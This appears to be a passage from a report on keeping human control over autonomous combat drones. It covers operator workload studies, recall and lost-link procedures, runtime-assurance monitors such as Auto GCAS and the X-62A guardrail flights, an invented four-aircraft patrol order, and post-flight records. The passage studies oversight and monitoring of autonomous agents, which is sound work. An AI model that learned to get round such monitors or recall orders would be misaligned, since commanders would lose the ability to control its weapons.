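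Real operators can manage fewer aircraft than the formula predicts, because requests arrive together and nobody works without pause. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated in-flight missiles to new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and grasp of the situation dropped significantly. The results suggested that performance falls once people are busy more than about 70% of the time, which would reduce the limits above to 21 for patrolling aircraft and one for fighting aircraft.

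One person can control many more machines when they are slow and take orders as a group. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University studied field exercises in which one commander directed more than 100 small drones and ground robots. The commander's estimated workload sometimes passed the overload threshold, but only briefly.

The way a person shares decisions with the software matters too. In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared three arrangements, with 12 people each controlling up to four simulated drones. Participants did the work by hand, approved the software's proposals, or let the software act unless they objected. Approving proposals had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. That is encouraging for requiring a person to approve weapons use, though the sample was small and the participants were not under fire.

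None of these participants was flying a fighter at the same time. Better equipment may help a little. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) reports that BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet display meant to turn fighter pilots into one-person command centres. A display can help the pilot find and read a request faster, but the pilot still has to decide. For planning, the number of aircraft matters less than how many are likely to need a decision in the same half-minute.

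### Recall and silence

Commanders should have two separate recall orders. "Hold fire" cancels every approval at once, and "come home" ends the mission. Over a working link, either order takes about a second to arrive, plus the time a person needs to decide to send it. Aircraft have to authenticate the order so that they don't obey a fake one sent by an enemy. Recall fails when the link is down or when the aircraft has already launched a missile that can't be aborted.

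When a conventional drone loses its link, it follows a fixed list of approved actions, so its crew know beforehand what it will do. An agent can do the same in stages. The controller's station sends a short signal every couple of seconds. After several missed signals, the aircraft cancels its weapon approvals, moves to a safe place and circles while it tries to reconnect. If it can't, it goes home. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) mentions such circles as a standard safe manoeuvre for aircraft, which cannot stop as a car can.

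The number of missed signals that should interrupt a patrol is a compromise. If one is enough, ordinary interference will keep interrupting it, but if the aircraft waits a full minute, commanders may be unable to withdraw its permission to act during that time.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance can enforce safety limits even when nobody is watching the aircraft. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a much simpler monitor checks whether its commands are about to break a safety limit. If they are, an already verified backup controller takes over or changes the command. The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the same design can supervise a neural network or a person.

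The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which stops fighters from flying into the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. As soon as the path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the way is clear, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

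In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. At that average rate of descent, all three calls came within about four seconds. The instructor had recognized the danger and given the right order, but the student could not hear him. Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, engaged at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

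Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably an earlier count, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel is buying a Lockheed system that can take control of an F-16 to prevent a crash.

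The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They chose this order because pilots might switch off a system that interfered with their flying. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. The designers therefore measured how long pilots themselves would wait before recovering, and decided that the software should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

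A monitor that controls weapons firing should probably put avoiding missed alarms ahead of avoiding false ones, because a false alarm loses a shot while a missed alarm may kill friendly forces. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar contrast with lift doors, where people tolerate needless reopening because the alternative is a trapped passenger.

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its record comes from aircraft flown by human pilots. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) nevertheless calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, because nobody can yet prove enough about how neural networks behave.

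A newer version has flown on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 in which a test pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, g-forces and area. Their software does not seize control all at once. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

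Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. The software kept the aircraft inside its height and area limits and passed all 14 test points, though the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Near the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as the pilot and software gave opposing commands, and the software intervened earlier than necessary. It could not yet avoid other aircraft. The flights show that the method can restrain a human pilot who is determined to oppose it, but they did not test it on an agent.

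Boundaries like these reduce the room an aircraft has to manoeuvre. A jet flying at 250 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of about 3.7 kilometres. If it is heading straight at the edge of its area, it has to start turning at least that far away. A 75-degree bank cuts the distance to about 1.7 kilometres but puts nearly 4 g on the aircraft. An agent chasing an opponent towards the boundary therefore has to break off before reaching it.

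An aircraft can also have several layers of monitoring. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a neural-network controller with three. The first monitors quantities such as speed and angle of attack, the second prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted area, and the third is a human safety pilot who backs up the second. On an uncrewed jet, the safety pilot would have to act over a radio link.

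A monitor needs accurate information. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and a monitor that calculates recoveries from the wrong aircraft weight could start them too late. A more basic limit is that a monitor's checks must be simple enough to verify. It can confirm that an aircraft is inside its area, has missiles left in its allowance and has a current approval, but it cannot confirm that the approved target is an enemy, because no simple, verified test for that exists.

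### A patrol of four aircraft

Suppose an operator aboard a radar aircraft supervises four CCAs that are guarding a stretch of sea. The commander has issued this invented order:

| Subject | Order |
|---|---|
| Area and time | Stay inside a marked box for 90 minutes, and fire only at targets inside it |
| Targets | Military aircraft that two independent sources identify as hostile |
| Weapons | Each approval covers one contact and one missile, and expires after 30 seconds |
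| Total shots | Four, then a new review by the commander |
| Under attack | Evade and warn the others without asking, but fire back only with approval |
| Lost link | After six seconds of silence, cancel approvals, keep guiding any missile already fired, and circle at the rear for five minutes before going home |

**An ambiguous track.** A silent contact appears 70 kilometres from the nearest CCA, flying towards it at 240 metres per second, a speed that fits either an airliner or a fighter. Only one radar has detected it, so the software cannot request a shot. Instead, it proposes sending one CCA closer to look with its infrared sensor. The operator agrees, then calls the contact on the international distress frequency and checks civil flight plans. If the CCA also flies at 240 metres per second, it takes 94 seconds to close to 25 kilometres. This procedure protects an airliner with a broken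 transponder, but it also gives a hostile fighter a minute and a half to fire first. The commander accepts that risk because nobody is aboard the CCA. If the evidence is still poor at 25 kilometres, the operator can avoid killing anyone by pulling the patrol back, though this gives up some of the sea it was covering.

Later, two sources identify another contact as a fighter, and the operator approves a shot. The CCA needs ten seconds to reach a firing position, but its link fails five seconds after the approval. The aircraft does not treat the link as lost until the eleventh second, so it fires at the tenth, even though the operator can no longer withdraw the approval. The order permits this, though the commander may not have noticed. A stricter order could require a fresh signal in the last second before launch, which would stop the shot if the link were bad and have almost no effect otherwise.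 The operator could then offer the target to one of the other three aircraft, with a new approval.

If an enemy fighter launches a missile from 40 kilometres away and the CCA keeps approaching, the missile will arrive in about 31 seconds. If the CCA waited 23 seconds for permission to evade, the missile would be only ten kilometres away, so the order rightly leaves evasion to the agent. Returning fire is harder. The launch is strong evidence of hostility, but the software still has to link the missile to the right aircraft, and a CCA that is running away can't easily shoot. The operator has to approve a shot by another CCA. Even if approval takes only ten seconds, the enemy may fire again in that time.

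The commander could have let the CCAs fire back at any aircraft that two sensors detected launching a missile. For an uncrewed patrol, the stricter rule seems better, since it risks losing a replaceable jet to avoid attacking an aircraft over a false launch warning. If the same four aircraft were escorting an F-22, the delay would endanger its pilot, and many commanders would choose the looser rule. They would then depend much more on the accuracy of the launch sensors.

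### After landing

After a mistaken shot, a review can prevent the same error on the next flight. Reviewers need records of what the sensors detected, what the software proposed, what the operator's screen showed, who approved what and when, and which version of the software was running.

After the 2016 dive, the instructor did not know whether Auto GCAS or the student had pulled the jet out. Air Combat Command reports that they worked it out only after the mission, from a recording of the student's head-up display.

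Poor records make disputes about an aircraft's software hard to settle. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021 that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves by the jet's ground-collision software. Lockheed counts only one, following a separate Pentagon review. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft. Lockheed could not run its usual analysis because it had too little data from the F-22's software. Experts can disagree even about whether a simple system saved a jet, so they will need much fuller records to judge why an agent chose its target.

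Someone also has to control changes made between flights. After the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026, General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and technical authorities approved the corrected software before the type flew again. The fault was in the autopilot, so closely monitoring the agent's tactics would not have caught it.

That review took weeks, but Lieutenant Colonel Jensen hopes faults can be corrected overnight. Runtime assurance helps shorten the process because engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the complex controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that it does not replace confidence in the controller itself, and Directive 3000.09 requires retesting of critical safety features after software changes. The probabilities Search calls for would also have to be measured again for each version. Updated software could fly thousands of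 simulated engagements overnight but hardly any real ones, so a careful commander would first use it on a quiet patrol, well away from other aircraft and with the weapons locked.
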